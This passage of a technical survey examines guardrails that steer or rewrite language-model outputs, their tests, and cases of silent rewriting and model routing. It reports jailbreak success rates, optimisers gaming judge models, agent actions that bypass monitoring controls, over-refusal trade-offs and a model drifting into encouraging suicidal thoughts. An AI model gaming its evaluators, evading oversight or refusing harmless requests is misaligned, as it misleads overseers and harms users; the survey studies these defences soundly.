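| Ministral-8B | 55.8% / 63.4% | 3.3% / 63.3% | 0.2% / 28.5% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 27.6% / 52.7% | 11.8% / 52.7% | 11.5% / 51.2% |

Blocking stopped slightly more attacks than steering, but it reduced Ministral's MMLU score almost to the level of guessing among four options. Steering left the score nearly unchanged. This fits Ray's argument that a false alarm does less harm when the guardrail rewrites an output than when it blocks it.

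The high figure for Qwen2 comes almost entirely from the adaptive attack, which succeeded every time. The other eight attacks succeeded 0.8% of the time on average. Three defences that alter prompts or check responses did worse than SaP on Ministral, with average attack success rates between 17% and 35%.

A boundary that accurately separates safe states from unsafe ones can still work poorly for steering unsafe states back to safety. An ordinary neural network of about the same size classified Ministral's states more accurately than SaP's polytope (92.9% against 90.8%), but it was much worse at steering them. The GCG attack succeeded 60% of the time when the network steered and 2% when SaP did. The AutoPrompt attack succeeded 74% of the time with the network, compared with 48% with no defence.

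Attack success measures only whether the model produced harmful text. A useful answer, a refusal and gibberish all count as successful defences, so these results don't show how often steering gave the user a useful answer.

### What the facets represent

To find out what individual facets had learned, Chen and colleagues trained a polytope with 50 facets on BeaverTails, a dataset with 14 categories of harm, using only the labels "safe" and "unsafe". They then hid particular words and measured how the facets' responses changed. In texts about child abuse, one facet responded mainly to kidnapping, another to sexual content, and a third to bullying and, less strongly, to violence. Some facets responded to several concepts, and many were rarely active.

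Researchers can name these facets only after training. An operator can't create a facet just by writing a rule, such as one against promising delivery dates. Training a facet for that rule would require labelled examples, and the facet might also respond to something else.

Uehara, Imai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification*, studied how many facets are needed. They trained a separate set for each BeaverTails category and found that for some categories, extra facets mostly duplicated existing ones. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes each state with a few active features. With these features, two facets were the best choice for 12 of the 14 categories on the model Qwen3.5-9B, and accuracy was around 95% to 99%. They tested the facets only for classifying states, not for changing them.

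### Curved boundaries and faster corrections

Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *BarrierSteer*, replaced SaP's flat facets with curved boundaries and its gradual search with a direct formula. They adapted the control barrier functions that keep a robot from hitting a wall. A trained function B(h) is positive inside the safe region and negative outside it. The change in the hidden state from one token to the next serves as the robot's velocity, u. When a state violates the boundary, the guardrail finds the closest velocity to the original that satisfies

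∇B(h) · u + αB(h) ≥ 0.

The first term is the rate at which B changes, so a state outside the region has to move back towards it, and the parameter α sets how strongly.

This formula takes 2.4 milliseconds per steered token, compared with 191 for SaP. Over 300 steered tokens, the delay would be 0.7 seconds instead of 57.

Tran and colleagues also retested SaP on 80 harmful behaviours that weren't in the training data. Each cell gives the success rate for nine HarmBench attacks, followed by the rate for an adaptive attack.

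| Model | No defence | SaP | BarrierSteer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 6.1% / 72% | 6.9% / 76% | 1.3% / 2% |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2% / 74% | 23.9% / 70% | 0.8% / 20% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9% / 62% | 5.4% / 63% | 0.7% / 25% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5% / 70% | 8.0% / 67% | 0.0% / 53% |

SaP did far worse on Llama2 and Ministral in Tran and colleagues' tests than in its developers' own. Tran and colleagues were testing a competing method, but they also required the safe region to cover unfamiliar kinds of harm, which is closer to what a deployed guardrail faces.

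The mathematical guarantee is modest. If a state is outside the safe region, each step multiplies the violation by at most e^(−α). The main tests used α = 0.01, which guarantees a reduction of about 1% per token. The guarantee covers the hidden states, not the text, and assumes the learned boundary captures what people mean by "safe". Tran and colleagues acknowledge both limits.

A higher α gives stronger corrections but makes the model less useful. On Qwen2, raising it from 0.01 to 1 cut the success rate of the nine HarmBench attacks to zero, but refusals on XSTest, which tests whether models refuse harmless questions, rose from 29% to 77%, and the MMLU score fell from 56% to 38%. Even at 0.01, Qwen2 solved only 13% of a set of maths problems, down from 25% without steering. SaP caused a similar drop.

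BarrierSteer makes it easier to add a category of harm. In one test, the researchers trained 14 boundaries separately, each on a different category, then merged them with a formula. The merged boundary reduced harmful outputs from 22.8% to 0.9%, while a single boundary reduced them to 4.7% on average. An operator could add a fifteenth boundary without retraining the others, but would still need labelled examples for it.

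### One direction or several

Many steering methods use a single direction instead of a region. *How to Tame a Multi-Headed Hydra?* (2026) gives the usual formula,

h′ = h + λd,

where λ is the strength. The direction d is the average hidden state when a behaviour is present minus the average when it is absent. In the two-dimensional case, d = (−1, 0) with λ = 0.4 moves (1.4, 0.5) to (1, 0.5), just as the facet did. But it also moves (0.7, 0.5), which was already allowed, to (0.3, 0.5). Applied to every token, the formula breaks non-interference.

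Researchers have studied refusal most closely. According to *Minionese* (2026), Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that removing one direction from a model's hidden states suppressed its refusals of harmful requests, while adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) later identified cones of up to five dimensions in which every direction controls refusal. *Minionese* also describes a 2025 study in which Zhao and colleagues separated a direction for harmfulness from one for refusal. A jailbreak can suppress the refusal while the hidden state still represents the request as harmful, so a guardrail that monitors only the refusal direction could miss the jailbreak.

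*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared the directions for 11 types of refusal. Their cosine similarities were typically between 0.4 and 0.6, and several pairs were almost at right angles. Yet steering along each direction produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. The study attributes this to a core of features that all types share, plus others that shape the style of the refusal. One direction may therefore be enough to make a model refuse more often, even though it doesn't describe everything involved in refusing.

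However, making a model more likely to refuse doesn't necessarily correct its answer. If a guardrail pushes the mould answer along the refusal direction, the user may get an apology and lose the good advice too, in effect as if the answer had been blocked.

### Side effects on safety

Developers also steer models for reasons unrelated to safety, such as personalisation, and this can weaken refusals. *Steering Externalities* (2026) traces the problem partly to the first few tokens, where steering shifts probability from refusals to cooperative openings. Steering also moves the hidden states of harmful requests towards those of harmless ones. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) links the weaker refusals to overlap between the steering vector and the refusal direction, and describes the model as leaving its "safety manifold". This is a metaphor for the states in which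 refusal training works, rather than a region that encodes a policy.

Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, measured the effect with steering vectors for corrigibility (accepting correction), power-seeking and self-awareness. They also tried to repair the vectors. If v is the original vector and r a direction of length 1, the repaired vector is

v* = v − (r · v)r.

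This projection changes the steering vector before deployment, not the hidden state at run time. Removing the standard refusal direction helped little, so Li and Kasneci trained r to restore refusals of harmful requests while limiting unnecessary refusals and changes to the steering vector's intended effect. The table shows average attack success across three behaviours and seven attack scenarios.

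| Model | No steering | Original vector | Refusal direction removed | Trained direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.5% | 35.0% | 33.6% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 9.0% | 26.8% | 18.8% | 7.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5% | 12.5% | 10.8% | 2.3% |

The repaired vectors kept between 88% and 113% of the intended effect, depending on the model. On harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, refusals rose at most 3.2 percentage points above the unsteered level. Without the limits during training, one repaired vector raised unnecessary refusals by 50 points.

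The similarity between two steering directions doesn't reliably predict whether steering one behaviour will affect the other. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measured these side effects across 67 behaviours and three models, and similarity explained at most 23% of them. The paper also proposes a method for ranking likely side effects, which could help an operator decide what to test before deployment.

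### Steering only when necessary

Conditional steering reduces interference by leaving most states unchanged. *Chain of Risk* (2026) uses an average safe state and an average unsafe state for each of several safety principles. It steers for a principle only if the current state is closer to the unsafe average. The test uses only the first eight tokens of the prompt, so it can't respond to harm that first appears later. *Conditioned Activation Transport for T2I Safety Steering* (2026) applies a similar idea to image generators. A learned function moves states towards what the paper calls a "safe manifold" only if they are close to the unsafe examples. This reduced the loss of image quality that constant steering causes.

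Effective steering depends on how the state is corrected as well as when. Tran and colleagues tested using BarrierSteer's boundary to trigger steering along a fixed direction. This stopped far fewer attacks than their full method, which calculates a new correction for each state.

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, use a simpler method that comes close to the two-dimensional example. They took a model's average hidden state in its normal role as an assistant and subtracted its average state when playing characters such as ghosts and bards. The result is a direction that measures how far the model is in its usual role. With v as this direction, scaled to length 1, and τ as the lowest value allowed, "activation capping" amounts to

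h′ = h + max(0, τ − h · v) v.

Capping leaves a state above the threshold unchanged and moves one below it just far enough to reach it. In a conversation with a simulated user in distress, Llama 3.3 70B drifted out of its usual role and eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts. Capping mitigated this, and Lu and colleagues report fewer harmful or bizarre responses overall without a loss of ability. But the threshold restores a familiar role and doesn't encode any particular rule, so a model can still give dangerous advice, such as mixing bleach and vinegar, while sounding like an ordinary assistant.

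The threshold also depends on the sample used to set it. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) reports that thresholds calibrated in English don't transfer to other languages. If a model's normal state in another language falls below the English threshold, capping will alter answers that have nothing wrong with them.

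## How rewritten outputs are tested, and what the tests miss

Most published guardrail scores measure detection, meaning how well the assessor separates payloads that break the policy from those that obey it. A rewriting guardrail also has to put something acceptable in place of what it removes, so a test of one needs more quantities:

| Quantity | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Violations missed | The share of policy-breaking payloads that the assessor passes |
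| Harmless payloads altered | The share of compliant payloads that the guardrail changes |
| Residual harm | The share of rewritten payloads that still break the policy |
| Information kept | How much of the acceptable content survives the rewrite |
| Task completed | The share of legitimate requests that the system fulfils |
| Delay | The extra time, reported separately for payloads that the guardrail rewrites |

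*TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for guardrails, reports the share of violations missed (the false negative rate) and the share of safe content flagged (the false positive rate). Both rates depend only on what is flagged, so guardrails that use the same assessor get the same scores however they rewrite the output. Suppose three such guardrails flag the mould answer. One replaces the paragraph about mixing bleach and vinegar, which produces chlorine gas, with a warning. Another replaces the whole answer with a phone number. The third deletes a swear word and leaves the bleach and vinegar paragraph in place.

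*EMBGuard* (2026), which covers robots and other physical agents, scores detection and correction separately. It measures whether the guardrail identifies the right hazard, then whether the agent's next action matches the remedy that annotators chose. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) separates the share of unsafe episodes in which the guardrail never intervenes from the share in which harm occurs. Harm is usually rarer than missed interventions, because an agent may fail to carry out a dangerous instruction. Harm can also occur after a rewriting guardrail intervenes, so testers have to examine those episodes too.

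It is harder to score how much information a rewrite keeps. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) measures how many tokens a rewritten text shares with the original, separately for safe and unsafe inputs. High overlap is good for safe inputs, but for unsafe ones it could mean either that the rewrite corrected the text precisely or that it failed to correct it.

Published delay figures can omit the slowest step. *Autonomous Topology Mutation* (2026) reports an average delay of 256 microseconds for a component that repairs tool calls, but a stand-in replaced the language model during the measurement, so the figure covers only the surrounding code. A real call to a language model could take thousands of times as long.

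### Who gets rewritten

Suppose a chatbot produces 10,000 outputs, of which 1% are unsafe. The assessor catches 90% of the unsafe outputs and wrongly flags 2% of the others:

- Of the 100 unsafe outputs, it catches 90 and misses 10.
- Of the 9,900 harmless outputs, it flags 198.

The rewriter therefore receives 288 outputs, of which 198 (about 69%) needed no change. The assessor judges 97.9% of all outputs correctly, which is lower than the 99% it would achieve by never flagging anything.

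The 69% depends heavily on how common violations are. In a test set where half the outputs are unsafe, the same assessor would catch 4,500 unsafe outputs and wrongly flag 100 safe ones, so only about 2% of the rewrites would be needless. A developer who tests on such a set will see very few rewrites of harmless text, although most rewrites in actual use will be of that kind.

The assumed false positive rate of 2% is not extreme. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) reports 4.00% for its guardrail on XSTest, which includes harmless prompts that sound unsafe, such as one asking how not to "bomb" a test at school. Ordinary traffic contains fewer such prompts. At 4%, the needless share in the example would rise to 81%.

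Whether altering those 198 outputs is better than blocking them depends on two more numbers. For illustration, suppose that a needless rewrite is 30% as bad for the user as a block, the upper limit in Ray's example, and that 5% of the rewritten unsafe outputs remain harmful.

| | Block | Rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful outputs delivered | 10 | 14.5 |
| Cost to users whose output was harmless, counted in blocked answers | 198 | 59.4 |
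| Unsafe drafts replaced with a safe answer | 0 | 85.5 |

Rewriting avoids the equivalent of 138.6 needless blocks but lets through 4.5 more harmful answers. Leaving aside the benefit of the 85.5 safe replacements, rewriting is worthwhile if a harmful answer does less damage than about 31 needless blocks. That is easily true for a rule against swearing, but probably not for advice that could expose someone to toxic gas in a bathroom. In that case, the operator should block unless the rewriter's residual harm is far below 5%.

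### When the checker also taught the rewriter

The easiest way to estimate the residual harm in that calculation is to use the guardrail's own assessor. PolicyMem's 99.1% acceptance rate and RAIL Guard's 96.9% pass rate both came from their own assessors, so they could mean that the rewrites were safe or that they exploited gaps in what the assessors detect.

Optimisation favours gaming a test over improving the output wherever gaming is easier. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an automatic optimiser that raised a system's score from 23.1% to 80.0% by imitating keywords that the judging model rewarded, although it had not been directed to them. *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (2026) found the same problem while training a guardrail to explain its verdicts. A reward for matching keywords quickly rose nearly to its maximum, but the explanations did not become consistent with the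 verdicts.

*Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) tests a model on examples kept out of training and scores its outputs with the same judge that supplied the training reward. This can show that the model hasn't memorised its training examples, but the model may still have learned to exploit the judge, which has the same weaknesses on new examples. The paper acknowledges that it has no independent measurements of how far people or other judges would agree with the scores.

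A rewriter can exploit an assessor's errors without any training. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes three ways a system can adapt to a faulty evaluator: changing the model's weights, selecting among several outputs, and revising a stored prompt. A guardrail that keeps rewriting until the assessor accepts the result is selecting among outputs, so any harmful version that gets through is one the assessor can't detect.

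An independent judge helps to the extent that its mistakes differ from the assessor's. Suppose the assessor misses 5% of harmful rewrites and the judge misses 10%. Both will miss 0.5% if their errors are unrelated, but 5% if the judge misses everything the assessor does. Two language models trained on similar text may be closer to the second case, even if different companies built them.

Human ratings can provide a more independent check. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024) has one language model both revise essays and grade them, and collects human ratings of the revisions. A widening gap between the two scores shows that the revisions are raising the model's grades without improving the essays in people's judgment. A rewriting loop could be tested the same way, with people rating the draft and every later version.

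In the example, even if human reviewers read all 90 rewrites of unsafe outputs and find no harm, the true rate of residual harm could be as high as 3.3%, at 95% confidence. The assessor's misses are harder to find, because only 10 of the 9,712 outputs it passed are unsafe. A random sample of 300 has a 73% chance of containing none of them. Reviewers could concentrate on outputs that the assessor nearly flagged, but they would then overlook violations that it classified as safe with high confidence.

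### Verdicts that depend on the policy's wording

Even an independent judge's verdict should depend on what the safety policy means. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) tested whether it does in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, using records of agents' behaviour from two public benchmarks. They kept each record fixed and changed only the policy that the judge had to apply.

Some changes preserved the meaning but restructured sentences, replaced "must not" with "is prohibited from", or moved exceptions from the middle of the text to a section at the start. Three annotators compared the versions on six points, including the scope of the rules and the list of exceptions, and accepted a rewording only if they all agreed it preserved every point.

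Language models can also give different verdicts on the same prompt. Weng and colleagues therefore ran each original prompt three times and subtracted the rate of disagreement between those runs from the rate at which rewording changed the verdict. A negative result means that verdicts changed less often after rewording than when the same prompt was repeated.

| Judge | Disagreement between identical runs | Extra changes, all equivalent rewordings | Extra changes, moved exceptions |
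|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.1% | 2.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6% | 6.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5% | 9.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6% | 6.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | −0.8% | −0.8% |

The overall effect was statistically significant for Claude, DeepSeek and Gemini. Moving the exceptions affected Claude and DeepSeek most, while Gemini was more sensitive to restructured sentences, which changed an extra 10.4% of its verdicts. Adding irrelevant details such as version numbers changed 2.5% to 10.5% of the four smaller models' verdicts.

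The judges' verdicts depended on the policy. When Weng and colleagues replaced a strict policy with a lenient one, between 32% and 71% of verdicts changed, almost all from "unsafe" to "safe". But an operator who changes only the layout of a policy may also change some verdicts by accident.

GPT-5.6 Sol, the only frontier model in the test, changed its answer about as often when the same prompt was repeated as when it was reworded. Weng and colleagues call 31% of its changes unreasonable because they occurred in clear cases after an equivalent rewording, but the rewording may not have caused them.

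Because identical runs can disagree, a guardrail that assesses a payload, edits it and reassesses it may record a success when the edit did nothing and the verdict changed by chance. A tester can estimate how often this happens by reassessing flagged payloads without editing them. The test should use the operator's own policy, because GPT-5.4-mini was the least sensitive of the four smaller judges to wording under one policy and the most sensitive under another.

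### What cleaned text still reveals

Researchers can measure residual harm more directly for personal data. They have a language model infer facts about the people in the cleaned text and count how many it gets right. *You Only Anonymize What Is Not Intent-Relevant* (2026) runs the same test on the original text as well, so the difference shows how much the cleaning reduced correct inferences.

Oh, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Subject-level Inference for Realistic Text Anonymization Evaluation*, applied several tools to 144 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights. Their measure of protection is

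1 − (personal facts still inferable) / (personal facts in the original),

where the facts include age, nationality and occupation. One tool, which recognises names and places and masks them, removed 99.7% of direct identifiers. Its protection score was only 0.33, so two-thirds of the facts remained inferable from the rest of the text. GPT-4.1, instructed to redact the same kinds of information, reached 0.67. But its texts scored 0.75 for readability and preserved meaning, compared with 0.87 for the other tool.

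The measure gives a person's sex the same weight as a passport number. The judgments are also public, so the inferring model may have seen some of them in training. The gap was smaller on short invented online posts, where the masking tool scored 0.60.

Protecting one person can also leave others exposed. Another method in the study repeatedly removes clues about a chosen person. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, it scored 0.47 for the applicant in each case but 0.36 for everyone in the judgment. A shop's guardrail might hide a customer's details but leave visible those of the neighbour who accepted her parcel.

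In *RAT-Bench*, Krčo, Yao and colleagues (2026) estimated whether an attacker could identify a person from text after a tool had removed personal details. They generated texts from American census records, ran them through 12 such tools, and had a language model infer what it could about the person. The attacker succeeded if it recovered a direct identifier, such as an address, or inferred facts that fewer than five people in the country were likely to share. Unlike a simple count of removed items, this measure gives a birth date more weight than a person's sex.

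The risk of identification was 44% when identifiers appeared in their usual form and 69% when they appeared in unusual forms, such as a spelled-out phone number. The tool that was best at reducing the risk often removed too much. Repeatedly rewriting a text against a simulated attacker worked well when the rewriter was given the exact facts to hide, but less well when it was given only a generic list.

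Ordinary conversation can reveal personal traits even without explicit self-descriptions. For *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) collected the ChatGPT histories of 1,057 users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They removed every message that a language model flagged as an explicit self-description, then had the same model infer the users' demographics from the rest. Its weighted F1 scores were 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age group.

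The model relied partly on stereotypes. It misclassified half of the women as men and correctly classified nobody aged 45 or over. The country result may also overstate what style alone reveals, because place names may have remained in the messages. The paper's introduction describes removing named entities, but according to its methods section, this filter was applied only in a separate audit.

Redaction does protect some information. In *SurrogateShield* (2026), a language model recovered the exact value behind a placeholder only 1.53% of the time. An e-mail address is hard to guess from context, but an occupation is often easier, and the ingredient in "mix bleach with [REMOVED]" may be easier still. One could test this kind of redacted answer by asking readers to fill the gap and comparing their guesses with those of people who saw only the question, since some readers would have known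 the answer anyway.

### Violations that no single step shows

All these tests examine one text or one record at a time. Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Policy Violations*, describe workflows in which every step passes its own check but the whole breaks the policy. Their four types come with examples from insurance and purchasing:

| Type | Example | Repair |
|---|---|---|
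| Authority creep | Three exceptions require a manager's review. Separate components reinterpret or merge four exceptions until one is left, so no manager sees the case. | Recount the exceptions from the original evidence |
| Threshold laundering | Losses above $250,000 require a referral. The check sees $210,000 and passes the case, then a later document adds $75,000. | Repeat the check on the final total |
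| Cumulative sum violation | An agent may spend $100 per purchase and $250 per day. It makes three purchases of $90. | Add a check on the daily total |
| Context collapse | A file goes through several summaries, each close to the one before. The reviewer receives one of five important facts. | Compare the decision with the original file |

Checking each step more accurately wouldn't help, because no single step contains the evidence. The same is true when an agent receives part of a refund and then asks for the rest.

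Context collapse is a particular risk for rewriters. In Kurady and colleagues' example, each summary differs from the one before it by 0.06 to 0.08 on their scale, which is within the tolerance, but the last differs from the original by 0.19. One summary keeps the amount of an earlier loss but drops the words "under investigation". A guardrail that compares each revision only with the previous version could lose a safety warning in the same way, so the final text should also be compared with the first draft.

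The repairs require the system to keep its original evidence, and some also require judgement. If one language model wrongly decided that an exception was immaterial, a second model with similar training may make the same mistake and report no violation. Kurady and colleagues offer a classification and a design but no experiments, so it's unclear how common these violations are. Three of the four authors list addresses at the company runctrl.ai.

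Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, give a general form for rules of this kind. A policy j is a function

πⱼ(A, P, s*, Σ),

which returns the probability that the next action would break the policy. A is the agent, P the path of steps it has already taken, s* the action it proposes, and Σ a record shared by all the company's agents. A policy that includes P can forbid an e-mail to an outsider after the agent has read confidential data, much like Schneider's rule about sending. One that includes Σ can also cover the case where one agent reads the data and another sends it.

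For most rules, the guardrail needs only a few running values from the path, such as the highest confidentiality level so far and whether a person has given approval. It then combines the policies into one score,

v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…(1 − πₙ).

Two policies with violation probabilities of 0.2 and 0.5 give a score of 0.6. The formula treats violations as independent, so it overstates the risk if the same fact triggers both policies.

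Kaptein and colleagues judge a system by how much useful work its agents complete while expected violations stay within a fixed limit. They also require policies to be deterministic, so that an auditor can reproduce each decision. GPT-5.4-mini, which gave inconsistent judgments in 6.8% of comparisons, wouldn't meet that requirement. Their paper is conceptual, and two of its authors work at the company Kyvvu.

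### Actions that never reach the guardrail

Checking whole paths works only if the guardrail monitors every step. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) lists 15 routes by which an agent can act on a computer and eight arrangements of controls, including one with no controls. An agent can send a tool call through a gateway, but it can also open a network connection directly or start a program that keeps running after the call ends.

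One test of coverage replayed a fixed set of 15 actions through real agent software. A sensor in the kernel, the core of the operating system, recorded what happened, for comparison with the control's own log. One arrangement combined the agent software's permission checks with a gateway. It checked all seven tool calls, but the other eight actions, which included writing files, starting programs and reading credentials, took effect unchecked.

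A control inside the kernel had nearly the opposite result, checking seven of those eight actions but missing all seven tool calls. On these figures, the two together would have left one action unchecked. But a kernel control has access to data such as file paths and network addresses, not the name of the tool or the conversation that led to the action. It can stop a program from running, as it did once in the test, but it has little information for correcting a refund.

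Toyoda and colleagues' replay covered only four of the 15 routes, and the results for the others come from analysis. An action also counts as "checked" if it passed through a control, even if the control made the wrong decision. The share of violations caught is therefore coverage multiplied by the detection rate. If violations were spread evenly over the 15 actions, an assessor that checked only the seven tool calls and caught 90% of the violations among them would catch 42% of all violations.

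## What goes wrong when rewriting is silent

Testers can compare a rewritten output with the original draft, but in a deployed system, the people and programs that rely on the output may not know there was a draft. Rewriting is silent if the guardrail doesn't report it to at least one of the user, the agent and the operator. A guardrail may report a change to one of them but not the others, and the kind of harm depends on which of them isn't told.

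### The user can't allow for the change

A user who receives a silently rewritten answer assumes the model wrote it. This does little harm in the mould example, where the guardrail replaced a recipe for chlorine gas with a warning. The warning is just as useful to a reader who doesn't know where it came from.

Silent rewriting matters more when the guardrail removes something the user needs. Suppose a nurse asks for the maximum daily dose of a painkiller, and the guardrail replaces the figure with general advice to be careful. If she sees a notice that the answer was changed, she can look up the figure elsewhere. Without one, she may conclude that the model doesn't know the figure or that there is no fixed maximum.

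Silent rewriting also hides the guardrail's mistakes from the people who could report them. In the earlier example of 10,000 outputs, 198 of the 288 rewrites altered harmless text. Those 198 users wouldn't complain, because they couldn't know there had been a better answer, and the operator might mistake the lack of complaints for accuracy. Operators also have a commercial reason to stay silent. Participants in Zheng and colleagues' study preferred vague partial answers, with no sign that anything was left out, over open refusals.

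### The agent plans on something that didn't happen

If a guardrail silently lowers the refund from 900 to 500 and the payment tool replies only that it succeeded, the agent's history still contains a call for 900. The agent then promises the customer 900, writes that amount on the ticket and closes the case. The customer sees the difference on her bank statement, and the next agent or employee to open the ticket starts from a false record.

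The guardrail could also change the history to show a call for 500. The agent would probably report the right amount. But its earlier reasoning and its messages to the customer still mention 900, so it may assume the 500 was its own mistake and request another 400. Returning the call to the agent for revision avoids both problems, because the agent writes the final call itself.

### Whether models notice edits to their own words

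An operator might hope that the agent will notice the change. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can tell their own earlier text from text that someone else inserted, in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*. They focused on safety tests that use such insertions, called prefills, and didn't test guardrails. But a guardrail that edits an agent's history similarly inserts text that the agent didn't write.

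The researchers started with 1,527 questions of taste, such as whether to choose indie games or blockbuster games, and kept those the model under test answered the same way across seven different wordings. They then inserted text arguing for the other option into the model's reasoning, into the first 25 or so words of its answer, or into the conversation as a complete earlier answer. Afterwards, they asked the model whether any of its text had come from elsewhere.

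Claude Opus 4.5 detected between 9% and 35% of the insertions, depending on where they were, and never flagged its own text as inserted. The published figures imply that the 9% was for complete earlier answers, the insertions most like a guardrail's rewrite.

The model also sometimes went back to its own preference without recognising the insertion. The table shows how often Opus 4.5 did one without the other.

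| Inserted text | Recognised it but followed it | Departed from it without recognising it |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the reasoning | 11% | 25% |
| Start of the answer | 28% | 12% |
| Complete earlier answer | 4% | 28% |

A silent rewrite may therefore not last. If the guardrail removes the bleach and vinegar from one answer, the model may include them again in the next, with no sign in its output that the earlier answer was changed. Preferences about games are weak evidence for this, but the possibility is a reason to check later answers as strictly as the first.

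Style was a strong clue that reasoning had been inserted. Anthropic's models recognised inserted reasoning much more often after a different model had reworded it, and less often when it imitated the tested model's own responses. A guardrail that uses a separate editor would leave stylistic clues when it rewrites a paragraph, but not when it only changes a number from 900 to 500.

Wang and colleagues also replaced single turns in existing conversations and tested 14 models on 2,772 items. When they asked the models to judge which turns had been replaced, the best, Claude Opus 4.6, ranked a replaced turn above an original one about 80% of the time. When they only asked the models to continue the conversation, the models almost never mentioned the replacement, and only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 ever did.

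Models recognized insertions more often when warned that their text might contain them, but the warning also led them to disown text they had written. Even without a warning, models could be poor judges of authorship. On records of programming tasks, Opus 4.6 disowned nearly everything, including most of its own successful work, while Gemini and GPT-5.2 were more likely to claim successes than failures as their own. So a general warning that "the guardrail may edit your calls" is a poor substitute for telling the agent which call changed and how.

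Inserted text can affect a model even when the model never mentions it. *From Simulation to Enaction* (Asvin G. and Lindsey, 2026) measured entropy, which rises as a model spreads its probability more widely over possible next tokens. Each of five large models had lower entropy when reading its own answers to 20 prompts than when reading any other model's answers. The effect grew with model size and was essentially absent in models of about 2 billion parameters. So an agent may be less certain when continuing from a rewritten passage than from its own text, although the experiment doesn't establish that its later work gets worse.

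### The operator loses the warning

A guardrail that corrects outputs well can hide the fact that the model is getting worse. Suppose an update raises the share of unsafe drafts from 1% to 3%, while the assessor and the rewriter have the same error rates as in the example of 10,000 outputs.

| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe drafts | 100 | 300 |
| Rewrites, including needless ones | 288 | 464 |
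| Harmful outputs delivered | 14.5 | 43.5 |
| Delivered outputs that the assessor would flag | 0 | 0 |

The last row assumes that the guardrail delivers only what the assessor accepts, and that the assessor always gives the same verdict on the same output. An operator who monitors delivered outputs with that assessor sees no change, although three times as much harm reaches users. The number of rewrites rises, but by only 61%, because the number of false alarms hardly changes. Having people review a sample of the flagged drafts would make the tripling easier to see.

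Refunds have the same problem. Clipping turns every excessive request into a payment of 500, so the accounts don't show the original amounts, which could have been evidence of an attack.

### Products that changed what users got

The best-documented cases involve changes to the model or its instructions, not edits to finished answers, so they resemble output rewriting to different degrees.

The oldest case is from February 2024, when Google stopped its Gemini app from generating pictures of people while it fixed the feature. Raghavan (2024), in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, explained that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people and had failed to account for requests where a range was plainly wrong, such as those about a particular historical setting. He promised extensive testing before the feature returned, but didn't promise to tell users when the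 system had adjusted a request. He also didn't say whether the tuning changed the model or added words to users' prompts. The case is only an analogy for silent rewriting, but it shows a hidden adjustment made for one purpose giving users something they hadn't asked for.

In September 2025, ChatGPT users found that some of their messages were going to a model they hadn't chosen. *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, an unreviewed account by a user, dates the discovery to September 27. The next day Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that OpenAI was testing a safety router, which could send individual messages to a different model when a conversation touched on sensitive or emotional topics. He said ChatGPT would name the active model "when asked". The software developer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced Turley's statement on his blog.

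Earlier that month, OpenAI had described this kind of routing for moments of "acute distress", as The Decoder reported, but Turley's description covered far more conversations. Users had no reason to ask about a switch they didn't suspect, and according to TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers*, they had trouble telling when one happened and couldn't turn the routing off.

In February 2026, a subscriber to Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, noticed that it had suddenly become slower and felt different. He turned on detailed logging and found that GPT-5.2 was answering in place of GPT-5.3-Codex, as he described in a forum post, *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026). OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* confirms that automated classifiers were sending traffic with signs of suspicious cyber activity to the less capable model.

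At that stage only a test version of the command-line program displayed a notice, and OpenAI promised notices in its other programs within days. The request logs already included the name of the model that answered, so OpenAI had a record of the switch before it had a reliable way to tell users. It also invited users to report wrongly flagged work, but they could do that only if they knew it had been flagged.

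In both OpenAI cases, a second model wrote a new answer, so there was no finished draft for a guardrail to alter. The cases resemble silent rewriting because users attributed the text to the wrong source.

The closest case began on June 9, 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. In its launch announcement, Anthropic promised to tell users whenever a safeguard passed their request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The promise covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means extracting a model's abilities to train a competitor.

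The announcement didn't mention a further safeguard for requests about developing frontier language models, but Anthropic described it in the system card, a 319-page safety document. In the original wording, quoted by Willison (2026), Fable 5 would still answer these requests itself, but the safeguard would limit its effectiveness and would "not be visible to the user". The methods could include altering the prompt, steering the model's hidden states, or fine-tuning a small part of the model.

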